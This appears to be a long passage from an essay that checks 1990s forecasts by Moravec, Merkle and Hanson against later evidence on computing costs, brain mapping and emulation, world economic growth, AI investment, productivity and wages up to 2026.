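Moravec's second claim, in *Power and Presence* (1998), was that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power." As evidence, he pointed out that AI researchers had only about 1 MIPS to work with from 1960 to 1990, and that robots and speech programs improved quickly once they had more.

Taken literally, the claim failed early. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) used Moravec's figure to predict that the best supercomputer would match the brain's computing power between 2004 and 2008. IBM's Blue Gene/L did so by October 2005, reaching 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, and Bostrom added a postscript admitting that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have followed. Ten years later Grace estimated that computing power equal to Moravec's figure for the brain cost about $3 an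 hour. She wrote that "we would already be in the robot revolution" if computing had been the only obstacle.

However, both comparisons use the computing needed to run a mind, and training one takes vastly more. By a common rule of thumb, a language model needs about two operations per parameter for each piece of a word it produces, and about six per parameter for each piece it reads in training. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion pieces of words. On a machine with Moravec's 10^14 operations a second, working at full speed:

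- Running it takes 2 × 10^11 operations per piece, so the machine produces 500 pieces a second.
- Training it takes 6 × 10^24 operations, or about 1,900 years.

Blue Gene/L could have run a capable model but would have needed about 730 years to train it. The lack of such models in the years after 2005 is therefore weak evidence against Moravec's forecast.

Moravec partly anticipated this. He expected factories to train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers, then copy the results into each robot. A thousand of the machines in the example would finish training in just under two years, so his guess was low by today's standards but far better than ignoring the problem.

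### How far hardware set the pace

His robot forecasts are a fairer test, because the computing power he called for arrived on time. In 1999 he expected robots with 5,000 MIPS, programmable for almost any simple chore, perhaps by 2010. By 2008 desktop computers had more than 10,000 MIPS, but no such robots existed. In his 2008 article he kept the date but raised the requirement to 20,000 MIPS. He also rated a guppy's brain at 10,000 MIPS, up from 1,000 in 1999. If the estimates rise when the expected ability fails to appear, they can't be used to predict when it will.

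In March 1998, Hanson had asked why, if computing sets the pace, one shouldn't fire most AI researchers and spend their salaries on computers for the rest. Moravec answered with the simple model behind his 2017 date. In that model, 1,000 researchers reach full AI in year 20; 125 researchers, each with eight times the computing, reach it in year 17; and ten, each with a $10 million computer, reach it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error. Hanson replied that the model was incomplete until it specified how many trials were needed and how people and machines combined to produce them. This was a good objection because ideas would then be a second input that could run short.

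Later data suggest that ideas contributed more than cheaper chips did. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimates that better methods improved language models as much as doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months would have, a much faster pace than the fall in chip prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, through better hardware, better algorithms and competition. If hardware improved by 49% a year, as in Epoch's recent series, it accounts for between a sixth and a quarter of that fall.

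This probably understates the role of hardware, because researchers need computers to find and test better methods. Moravec's example is software that reads printed text. On 10-MIPS machines, programmers designed detectors for the parts of letters by hand. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Faster computers made learning practical, though they didn't supply the idea, and much the same is true of language models. Hanson, who expected software to be the hard part, was right that the hardware would come first.

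Spending mattered more than either man expected. In Epoch's recent series, spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, while computing per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5. The amount of computing sold per quarter therefore doubled a little over five times, with about four of those doublings coming from higher spending and only 1.3 from cheaper computing.

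Moravec had dismissed this route in 1998, when he was asked why nobody would invest in a supercomputer for AI. He said there was too little belief that it would pay, and that he was happy "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". He made the same mistake in setting a $1,000 threshold. Grace pointed out that a machine able to do $50-an-hour work for three years should be worth about $1 million, so buyers had no reason to wait until it cost as little as a home computer.

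His 2017 date for AI with full human performance was wrong, and computing prices fell more slowly than in his model, where they halved every year.

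## Progress in mapping and simulating brains

Besides cheap computing, uploading requires mapping a brain in enough detail to copy it. In 1989, Merkle wrote that a full map of the human brain's connections was a few decades away, and he backed the forecast with an engineering plan and a budget.

### Merkle's billion-dollar map

*Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* proposes cutting a whole brain into about 70,000 sections, each one micron (a thousandth of a millimeter) thick. Electron microscopes would photograph every section, because the thinnest nerve fibers are about as small as a light microscope can resolve. To show the inside of a section, a microscope would take about 300 views from different angles, and a computer would combine them as a CT scanner does. Software would then trace every neuron and reduce it to a "stick figure" that records its branches, type and synapses.

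Merkle wanted to resolve details of 10 nanometers, which meant dividing a brain into 1.3 × 10^21 cubes. He somewhat arbitrarily chose 1,000 microscopes and a three-year schedule, and priced the parts.

| Item | Merkle's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 electron microscopes at $500,000 each | $500 million |
| Cutting and handling the sections | $7 million |
| Turning the images into digital data | $62 million |
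| Storing the finished map | Under $200 million |
| Computing, at 10,000 operations per cube | $340 billion in the late 1980s, $34 million twenty years later |

The items add up to about $800 million once computing is 10,000 times cheaper. Merkle assumed that the price of computing would fall a hundredfold every decade, and concluded that the whole project should cost less than $1 billion within one to two decades.

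Much of Merkle's work was careful. He calculated that the raw images would fill about 10^22 bits, or 1.25 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), and planned to analyze them as they arrived instead of storing them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, but it allows two bytes for each cube of tissue, while Merkle allowed about one.

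The software for tracing neurons was the weak point. Merkle reasoned that computers would eventually learn to do it, since people can do it by eye, but he admitted this could take a few years or a few centuries. Yet his list of assumptions describes the software as close to the state of the art. As a first goal, perhaps a decade away, he proposed having a computer analyze a cube of brain tissue 100 microns on a side without human help.

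### Simulation and emulation

To upload a brain, researchers would have to map it, learn how each part behaves by studying living cells, and run the resulting model. Even a perfect map would complete only the first step. In 2008, when this work was largely theoretical, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote a roadmap for the whole process. They distinguished a simulation, which produces the right outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes as the brain.

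Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. An emulation would have the memory unless the person had forgotten it.

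In Hanson's wage argument, an employer who wants a contract lawyer needs the right outputs and may not care how the worker produces them. But Hanson proposes to get those outputs by copying a brain, which works only if the copied parts behave as the originals do.

### A worm with a complete map

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a millimeter long and has about 300 neurons. White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, White's team had a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory that couldn't handle the task, so they traced neurons through printed micrographs with colored pens. The map combines parts of five animals, including a larva and a male. It contains about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

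The worm is a natural test of Hanson's comparison between uploading and porting software. The whole "program", which was tiny, was available eight years before his essay, but researchers lacked the "language", a description of how each cell responds to its neighbors.

Researchers still lack much of the data needed to simulate a worm's nervous system. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, simulates the neurons, muscles and body of the roundworm C. elegans. The simulated worm can crawl, but signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so nothing the body encounters affects the neurons. Biologists had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels (the pores that control a cell's electrical activity), so OpenWorm's developers borrowed values from other species for the rest.

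BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, feeds information from the surroundings back to the neurons. It has 136 neurons and 96 muscles, and it moves in a realistic zigzag toward a chemical source. Its developers used the map to decide which cells to connect, but they had to fit much of the rest. They checked five neurons against electrical recordings, assigned values to the others by functional group, and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms.

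In 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the biology. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the trend they found holds, extending the forecast from 20 time steps to 180 would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### The fly brain and its one adjustable number

An adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, over 400 times as many as the worm has in its whole body. Software now draws the neurons' outlines, and people correct its mistakes. In 2018, reconstructing one fly neuron took a person 11.2 hours on average. The FlyWire project, which published a complete map of a female fly's brain in 2024, cut the checking to 19 minutes per neuron, though this still added up to 33 years of human work.

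Philip Shiu and colleagues published a working model based on the map in *Nature* the same year. Each of its 127,400 neurons adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The team inferred from each neuron's chemical transmitter whether it excites or inhibits others. The model has one adjustable number, the strength of a synapse, which is the same for all 50 million synapses. The team set it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors 100 times a second made a neuron that extends the proboscis (the feeding tube) fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

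The team then switched neurons on and off in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct. This is the best evidence so far for Hanson's porting idea, because crude copies of the parts, wired correctly, reproduced results that nobody had programmed in.

However, this evidence covers only a small part of what a fly does. The tests focused on feeding and cleaning the antennae, behaviors in which sensation leads fairly directly to movement. The model's neurons do not fire unless stimulated, and it has no gap junctions, hormones or learning. Researchers have not yet simulated a whole fly brain with the constant background activity of a living one.

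### A virtual body for the fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to groom itself and then eats. Eon co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the fly the first whole-brain emulation to connect senses and movement in a closed loop, according to Futurism.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team combined Shiu's brain model with a published model of fly vision and a published body that has 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, simulated taste and touch activate sensory neurons in the brain model. A few of a fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain toward the body, then control such things as speed and steering. The team chose by hand how strongly each of these few affects the body. Separate controllers,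 trained to imitate walking flies, move the legs. The visual neurons have so little influence on behavior that the company calls their activity somewhat "decorative".

So the video adds little evidence that the brain model is accurate. The trained controllers produce the leg movements, and Shiu's model had already reproduced the neural activity behind feeding and grooming without a body. The new part is the connection between brain and body, which the team had to invent.

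Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, soon showed that connecting a brain model to a virtual body can mislead. Her team attached a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to link the worm's motor neurons to the fly's leg muscles. The hybrid walked, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A virtual fly's ability to walk therefore doesn't prove that the model controlling it reproduces a fly's brain.

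The comparison with Eon is imperfect. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, while the company describes imitation and hand-chosen links. But the same check would help in either case: replace the brain with a randomly wired one and see which behaviors disappear. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, said it was unclear whether Eon's model was any more accurate than a random network, because the company hadn't published the details. Shiu, who is Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the result was not a full copy of a fly. (He is also an author of the 2025 report on brain emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues disclose in its web edition that he owns shares in Eon.)

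A newer map covers some of what Eon had to improvise. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) announced the publication of the complete wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, more neurons than any earlier brain map. Researchers can use it to follow signals from the senses through the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles. It comes from a single animal (Janelia Research Campus, *Male CNS Connectome*), unlike the original worm map. A finished version was already public in 2025, so the formal publication in 2026 does not reflect another year of progress.

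### From fish to people

Progress falls off sharply with size. Except for the male fly, the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What simulations have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | All, in several individuals | About half | Crawling, steering toward a chemical |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain, 166,000 with nerve cord | All, in both sexes | Much of the brain, but often without separating single cells | Feeding and grooming circuits, motion vision |
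| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished in 2025 | About 80% | Eye control, holding position in a current |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of brain volume, mostly unchecked | About 1% | Activity in patches of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% of brain volume, mostly unchecked | Hundreds at most | Rough activity patterns, with estimated wiring |

The zebrafish larva may soon be more informative than the fly, because it is transparent and researchers can watch nearly its whole brain at work. One data set covers about 70,000 neurons in a single fish over two hours. Januszewski and Jain report the public release of a preliminary version of a data set that combines neural activity and wiring from the same fish. Such paired data are very rare, and they let researchers test directly how well structure predicts function. However, the recordings capture only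 about one image a second, while the fastest neurons in the fish act roughly a hundred times faster.

In mice, the largest detailed map covers a cubic millimeter of visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons. Software has found 523 million synapses there, but by January 2025 people had checked only some 1,700 of the long fibers that carry signals between cells. The next projects aim to map ten cubic millimeters, or 2% to 3% of the brain. In March 2026, the startup Eon planned to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. At the current pace of mapping, Eon would have to guess nearly all of the wiring.

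The largest human sample, which came from epilepsy surgery, is also about a cubic millimeter. Its images take up 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes). Software identified about 16,000 cells, and experts needed over three and a half hours to correct the reconstruction of each neuron. The original release included 104 corrected cells.

### Why the wiring doesn't determine behavior

A bare wiring diagram doesn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the neuron receiving it. Suppose neuron C receives ten synapses from neuron A and ten from neuron B. If both excite C, it fires most when A and B are active together, but if B inhibits C, it may fall silent when both are active.

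Researchers can often tell whether a synapse excites or inhibits. Merkle already knew that the two main types of synapse in the cortex look different under an electron microscope. But these microscope images show little about the receptors at each synapse or the ion channels in each cell, which determine how strongly a signal acts and how readily the cell fires. Merkle hoped that chemical stains would provide this information. Newer methods provide it for about 20 proteins at a time in small samples, after swelling the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve finer details.

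Recordings of living neurons can fill some of the gaps, but they rarely determine the strengths of the synapses, because different combinations of strengths can produce the same activity. A model may match a recording for the wrong reasons and then fail in a new situation. Stimulating one neuron and watching the others is a better test. Randi and colleagues did this in the worm's head and measured the effects between 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often traveled differently than expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that spread beyond their synapses. The worm's genome encodes over 300 neuropeptides, a family of such chemicals, and none of the worm simulations includes them.

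The same wiring can also produce different behavior in the same animal. For example, a fly reacts differently to sugar when it is hungry than when it has just eaten. In worms of the same age, as many as 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between individuals, and researchers don't yet know how much these differences matter.

The maps are still useful. A fly's 140,000 brain neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, but only 0.01% of them share a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues point out that researchers could therefore focus on roughly 2 million pairs when measuring how neurons influence one another. That shortcut assumes unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other, and the worm results cast doubt on this.

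No one has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. In mice, scattered light limits imaging of single cells to the outer 1 to 1.5 millimeters of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recordings this complete will never be possible in humans. This doesn't rule out uploads, because Hanson's method doesn't require recording a whole living brain. But scientists would have to learn in small animals how to predict a cell's behavior from its structure and chemistry, and then rely on those rules in a brain where they couldn't check most of the results.

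### Scoring Merkle

Merkle's forecast has until 2029 to come true, but it will almost certainly fail. The largest human map covers less than a millionth of the brain, and Januszewski and Jain write that mapping the whole organ is not yet possible. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel. Better AI could greatly speed up the tracing, but it couldn't get a whole brain imaged in three years.

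Merkle's two decades ended in 2009, and mapping a brain still costs far more than he forecast. His budget comes to about one cent per neuron, or three cents after inflation. Mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish, both in 2025 dollars. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and that is probably too low because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

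A short summary of the report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), shows the cost of mapping heading toward $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the cost of a human brain map down to around $100 billion. The cost fell from $16,500 per neuron in 1986 to $100 in 2025, halving about every five years. To reach $1 by 2030, it would have to halve every nine months. The cost of checking the maps has recently fallen at roughly that pace, as the fly projects show. But as checking gets cheaper, imaging makes up more of the total cost, and better software reduces the cost of microscopes much less than the cost of checking.

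### Where the plan went wrong

Computing has improved as much as Merkle needed. Performing his 10,000 operations per cube over three years would take about 2,600 of NVIDIA's RTX 5090 graphics cards running at peak speed. At the 2025 list price, those cards cost about $5 million, far below his $34 million.

Microscopes fell short of Merkle's plan by a factor of about a hundred, since he used 3,000 microscope-years and the modern estimate implies 300,000. He thought he was being conservative because he assumed no improvement in electron beam strength. But his schedule also required each microscope to photograph a new field every 2.4 milliseconds while the section moved beneath it, which he acknowledged would take equipment nobody had built.

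Software took decades longer than Merkle hoped. His 100-micron cube was due around 1999. Twenty years later, Motta and colleagues mapped about half that volume of mouse cortex, which took 4,000 hours of human work. In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used swollen tissue and a light microscope to image a volume equal to Merkle's cube in six and a half hours, and showed that they could trace the neurons in it. This was a major advance, but at that speed a single microscope would need about a million years to image a human brain.

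The improvement in tracing came largely from neural networks trained on examples. Merkle had expected mainly that brain research would help AI. He wrote that AI researchers seemed no closer to common-sense intelligence after decades of work, and that analyzing natural brains might be faster than rediscovering their principles independently. AI instead advanced without a map of the brain and then became the main tool for making one.

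Running an upload also looks harder than Hanson assumed in 1994. In the web edition of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a human brain would take about 10^19 operations a second and one to three petabytes of memory. That is 10,000 times the speed and roughly 8 to 24 times the memory he allowed for. These estimates are very rough. For a mouse brain, for example, the web edition's estimate of the required speed is 50 to 100 times the full report's.

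Computers can now simulate a network as large as a human brain. Lu and colleagues ran 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. They estimated the connections from brain scans that can't show single neurons, so the network isn't a copy of any person's brain.

Learning how the parts behave has been the slowest task, and Merkle's report mostly left it for another paper. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* names the shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. It estimates that the capacity to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, far slower than the hundredfold improvement in computing per decade that Merkle's budget relied on. According to its summary, faithful models of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, could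 arrive within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. Human brain models are a decade or more away, by the same estimate, and would probably need funding on the scale of the Human Genome Project or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

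## World economic growth from 1998 to 2026

Anyone can check Hanson's growth forecasts before uploads exist, because they concern total output, which governments already measure. From 1998 to 2026 world product grew by about 3.6% a year, or 3.5% as a continuous rate, which gives a doubling time of just under 20 years. Every numerical forecast he made for the period was for faster growth.

### Growth year by year

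The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates world growth by combining the inflation-adjusted growth of individual countries. The figures below for 1998 to 2017 come from an older copy of its series in DBnomics' *World*, and those for 2018 to 2024 come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from the IMF's October 2026 outlook, as reported in Lawder's *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The 3.1% for 2026 is a forecast.

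| Years | Growth in each year (%) | Average | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2002 | 2.6, 3.6, 4.8, 2.5, 3.0 | 3.3% | 21 years |
| 2003–2007 | 4.3, 5.4, 4.9, 5.5, 5.6 | 5.1% | 14 years |
| 2008–2012 | 3.0, −0.1, 5.4, 4.3, 3.5 | 3.2% | 22 years |
| 2013–2017 | 3.5, 3.6, 3.5, 3.4, 3.8 | 3.5% | 20 years |
| 2018–2022 | 3.6, 3.0, −2.7, 6.7, 3.8 | 2.8% | 25 years |
| 2023–2026 | 3.3, 3.4, 3.5, 3.1 | 3.3% | 21 years |

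The world economy grew fastest in 2021, when it rebounded from the pandemic. Gweder, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Global Growth Showed Resilience in 2026Q1*, put growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.7%, slightly below the typical quarterly rate of 0.8% from 2023 to 2025.

These figures weight countries at purchasing power parity, which values the same goods equally wherever people buy them. A haircut in Delhi counts as much as an identical one in Chicago. At market exchange rates it counts for much less, so fast-growing poorer countries get a smaller weight and world growth looks slower. The IMF put 2025 growth at 3.4% at purchasing power parity and 2.9% at market rates, and its October outlook raised the purchasing power parity figure to 3.5%. From 2008 to 2026, the doubling time is about 22 years at purchasing power parity and 28 years at market rates.

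Purchasing power parity is the fairer basis for scoring Hanson's forecasts, because his historical series measured output by how many people it could support. It also gives higher growth figures, which favors him because all of his forecasts were too high.

### How the forecasts did

The table compares what each forecast implied for the 28 years after 1998. The rates are continuous, to match Hanson's.

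| Forecast | Yearly growth | Rise in world product, 1998–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's preferred growth-mode fit | 5.3%, rising | 4.4-fold |
| No change from a 15-year doubling time | 4.6% | 3.6-fold |
| Hanson's growth model, before machine labor | 4.3% | 3.3-fold |
| Measured growth | 3.5% | 2.7-fold |
| No change from the IMF's 1990–1997 average | 3.1% | 2.4-fold |

The growth-mode fit did worst, scoring −0.6 against a steady 15-year doubling time and lower still against the measured average of the 1990s. The growth model's 4.3% scores +0.3 against the first baseline and −0.6 against the second, so whether Hanson beat "no change" depends on which baseline the scorer picks. I see no neutral choice, because the 15-year figure was Hanson's own, but the IMF's numbers for the 1990s were a better guide to what followed.

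Part of the gap comes from how growth is measured. De Long's series, which Hanson used, includes a fourfold allowance for better products since 1800, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year if spread evenly over two centuries. Adding the same allowance to the IMF's figures raises measured growth to 4.2% a year, close to a 15-year doubling time but still a full percentage point below the growth-mode fit.

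The fit looked much better from 2004 to 2007, when it implied growth of about 5.1% a year and the world economy grew 5.2%. The growth model looked good too, since growth from 1999 to 2007 averaged 4.3%, exactly its baseline. Hanson would have scored well just before the financial crisis. Growth has averaged 3.2% since then, while the fit implied a rise from 5.2% to 5.7%.

One reason is that China has less catching up to do. IMF figures show China's growth slowing from 8.3% a year in 2008–2017 to 5.0% in 2025. Coefficient Giving gives a deeper reason to doubt any curve that keeps accelerating. Such curves rely on rising output to support a larger population, but from about 1880 richer people had fewer children instead.

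The growth model's error is easier to trace because Hanson stated his inputs. If population grows about 1.2% a year instead of the 1.5% he assumed, and computer prices fall 28.2% a year, as Epoch AI found for graphics chips, the model's growth rate drops from 4.3% to 3.9%, which removes about half the error.

World growth in 2025 was far too slow to match the forecast of a doubling time of one to two years, which had a median date around 2025. Even a two-year doubling time means growth of 41% a year, which would have added more than $80 trillion to world product in 2025. The actual increase was about $7 trillion. In April 2026, the IMF projected growth of only 3.1% for 2031.

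### The investment ratio fell

Hanson got the date 2150 by extending a line through two values of the ratio (g + n) / (3% + g), where g is growth per head and n is population growth. The ratio was 34% in 1825 and 68% in 1995, so on that line it should have reached 74% by 2026.

The IMF's tables allow a rough update. In 2025 total output grew 0.3 points faster than output per head in advanced economies, and 1.0 points faster in emerging and developing ones, where most people live. World population growth was therefore about 0.9%. With total growth of 3.3%, the average for 2023 to 2026, g is 2.4% and the ratio is

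3.3 / (3 + 2.4) = 61%.

The ratio is 60% using only 2026 and 63% using only 2025, so the climb has not continued. The ratio reached about 74% during the boom of 2003 to 2007, ahead of Hanson's line, and then fell.

Almost all of the ratio's fall since 1995 comes from slower population growth (n), which dropped from 1.4% to 0.9%, while total growth is nearly the same as the 3.4% Hanson used. The fall is therefore very weak evidence of whether people save more or less, which the ratio was meant to measure. With thirty more years of ordinary growth included, a line drawn from 1825 through the new figure would reach 100% in the early 2300s instead of 2150.

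### How a boom can hide in the total

World growth is an average across sectors, so a small sector can grow extremely fast without noticeably changing it. If the AI sector made up 0.1% of the economy and doubled every year while everything else grew 3%, the whole economy would grow about 3.1% in the first year.

| Year | AI sector | Everything else | Growth of the whole economy that year |
|---|---|---|---|
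| 1 | 0.2 | 102.9 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 109.2 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 115.8 | 4.4% |
| 7 | 12.8 | 122.9 | 7.9% |
| 10 | 102.4 | 134.3 | 30% |

For the first three years, ordinary fluctuations would swamp the effect. By the seventh nobody could miss it.

After its offshore oil fields opened, Guyana's economy grew about 6.5-fold between 2019 and 2025, including 63% in 2022, according to the IMF's yearly figures. Hanson's model predicts this sort of growth for the whole world, but Guyana's growth made no visible difference to total world output.

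Falling prices can keep a fast-growing sector from noticeably raising total growth for much longer than the table suggests. The sector in the table comes to dominate because its share of spending rises. But if chip makers sell twice as many chips at half the price, buyers spend no more than before. A sector's contribution to growth is roughly its share of spending times its own growth rate, so a sector that stays at 2% of spending adds only two percentage points even in a year when its output doubles. Computers were in this position for decades.

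The share of income going to computers is therefore a better early sign of machine labor than growth is. In Hanson's model, 2% of income goes to computers while they are only tools, and nearly 27% once they have replaced human workers.

### Spending on AI

The IMF said that AI investment might exceed $2 trillion in 2026, according to 陈 (2026), *IMF：AI投资今年或超2万亿美元*. That is about 1.6% of world output at market exchange rates. In Epoch AI's series, buyers spent $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. That is 0.2% of world output, up from about 0.015% in early 2023.

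These are shares of spending, not income, so they aren't exactly comparable to Hanson's 2% and 27%. But they are close to his figure for tools and far from his figure for machine workers. The speed of the rise is more interesting than the level, because Coefficient Giving's 2021 list of objections to explosive growth included the lack of any sign of it in any part of the economy. Spending on AI chips has since risen fifteenfold in under three years. However, new industries often grow fast from a small base, and some of the money in 2026 paid for higher chip prices.

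The boom is large enough to affect whole countries. The IMF reports that Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, grew 8.7% in 2025. In April 2026 the IMF expected South Korea, a big producer of memory chips, to grow 1.9% that year. *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026) reports that by October the IMF had raised this forecast to 3.3%.

Other events cancel out much of this effect in the world total. Lawder describes AI investment as offsetting the energy shock from the war in the Middle East, which kept oil above $100 a barrel. The gains are also concentrated, with 32 economies accounting for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in the IMF's April forecast.

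US totals also obscure the effect of AI spending. According to the IMF, total US investment, which includes housing and factories as well as data centers, grew 2.7% in 2025, less than in 2024. The country also imports much of its AI hardware, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate output.

So far AI investment has mainly raised demand. Producing the chips and buildings that firms order adds to output whether or not the AI turns out to be useful. The IMF considers it an open question whether the investment will also raise productivity, the effect that Hanson's model depends on.

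### American productivity

Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, is where such an effect should appear. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives these averages for American businesses outside farming:

| Period | Yearly productivity growth |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
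| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth has clearly picked up since the 2010s, but only to its long-run average, and the recovery began several years before businesses made much use of AI. At 2.3% a year, output per hour takes about 30 years to double.

Productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Growth in a single quarter is weak evidence and less steady than growth over a full year, because converting it to an annual rate magnifies any error about fourfold. The bureau first estimated the quarter's rate at 3.6%.

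Over that year, productivity rose 5.0% at nonfinancial corporations but fell 0.1% in manufacturing. Either a broad acceleration or a temporary upswing might begin with a few good years in one part of the economy, and one year of data isn't enough to tell them apart.

### Is productivity growth exponential?

In both his growth modes and his model of machine labor, Hanson assumes that steady progress means a constant percentage increase each year. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, argue that productivity instead rises by a constant amount. They study total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labor and capital don't explain, which is roughly what A stands for in Hanson's formula.

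In an additive model of American productivity, with the 1947 level set to 1, productivity gains 0.025 every year. That is 2.5% growth at first, but the same gain is only 1.25% after 40 years, when productivity has doubled, and 1% after 60. An exponential model fitted to 1947–1983 predicts far too much productivity for 1984–2019, and economists have long puzzled over the resulting "slowdown". The additive model, fitted to the same years, predicts the later path well, so under it there is no slowdown to explain.

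Jones and colleagues tested the models more formally on American data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out most of the Second World War. They had each model forecast productivity ten years ahead, using only the data available at the time, and scored it by the probability it had given to the actual result. The results did not clearly favor either model until the 1960s. By 2022 the additive model had almost all of the probability, even when the starting probabilities strongly favored the exponential model. The additive model also forecast better for most countries in a sample of 23, and the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30% to 60% larger.

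Output per hour can still grow faster than a straight line, because firms add capital as productivity improves. But its percentage growth would slowly decline, which would help explain why Hanson's baseline was too high. If technology improves by a fixed amount each year from 1998, starting at his 1% a year, its growth averages 0.88% through 2026. Together with the corrected figures for population and computer prices, this lowers his model's growth rate to 3.6%, almost the measured rate. Adjusting inputs afterward makes it easy to match a known number, so this result helps diagnose the forecast's error but doesn't count in its favor.

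The paper tests only two models and acknowledges that a slightly upward-bending curve might fit as well as a straight line. The line also cannot extend far into the past, because subtracting 0.025 a year from the 1947 level would put productivity at zero in 1907. The additive model can still fit earlier data because the yearly gain was smaller then. In the American data, it roughly tripled between the 1930s and 1950, as several new technologies spread. Neither model predicted that increase, and both forecasts for the 1950s were too low.

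## Wages, jobs and labor's share of income to 2026

Higher productivity helps workers only if their pay rises with it. In Hanson's growth model, wages keep pace with output per head as long as machines do few jobs. American pay has risen much more slowly than output since 1998, and by most measures it fell slightly after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

### Pay since the 1990s

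The median full-time employee in the United States earned $523 a week in 1998 and $1,232 in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The 2026 figure is from *Median Weekly Earnings Reach $1,232 in Third Quarter 2026* (2026). Consumer prices roughly doubled over that period. In 1982–84 dollars, the median rose from about $321 to $368, or 15% in 28 years (0.5% a year). The 1998 median was slightly below the $325 that FRED's *Employed full time* series gives for the third quarter of 1979.

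Average pay did a little better. Production and nonsupervisory employees, about four-fifths of the private workforce, earn roughly a fifth more per hour, after inflation, than they did in 1998.

The measures give different results for the latest year. The hourly and weekly averages below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Earnings* (2026), and the compensation figure comes from the bureau's productivity release.

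| Measure | Change over the year to the third quarter or September 2026, after inflation |
|---|---|
| Median weekly earnings, full-time employees | −1.9% |
| Average hourly earnings, all private employees | −0.7% |
| Average weekly earnings, all private employees | −0.1% |
| Average hourly compensation, including benefits and bonuses | +0.7% |

Compensation includes bonuses and stock options, which go mostly to high earners, so it can rise while the median falls. The falls came from inflation rather than pay cuts, as average hourly earnings rose 3.0% in dollars while prices rose 3.7%, in a year when war had pushed up the price of oil. The table shows nothing like the fall in Hanson's example, where competition from machines halves wages every two years, a drop of 29% a year.

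Pay has lagged behind productivity in other rich countries too. The International Labour Organization's *Global Wage Report 2022–23* found that productivity in 52 high-income countries had grown 12.6 percentage points more than real wages since 1999. It also estimated that real wages worldwide fell 0.9% in the first half of 2022, their first fall this century, again mainly because of inflation.

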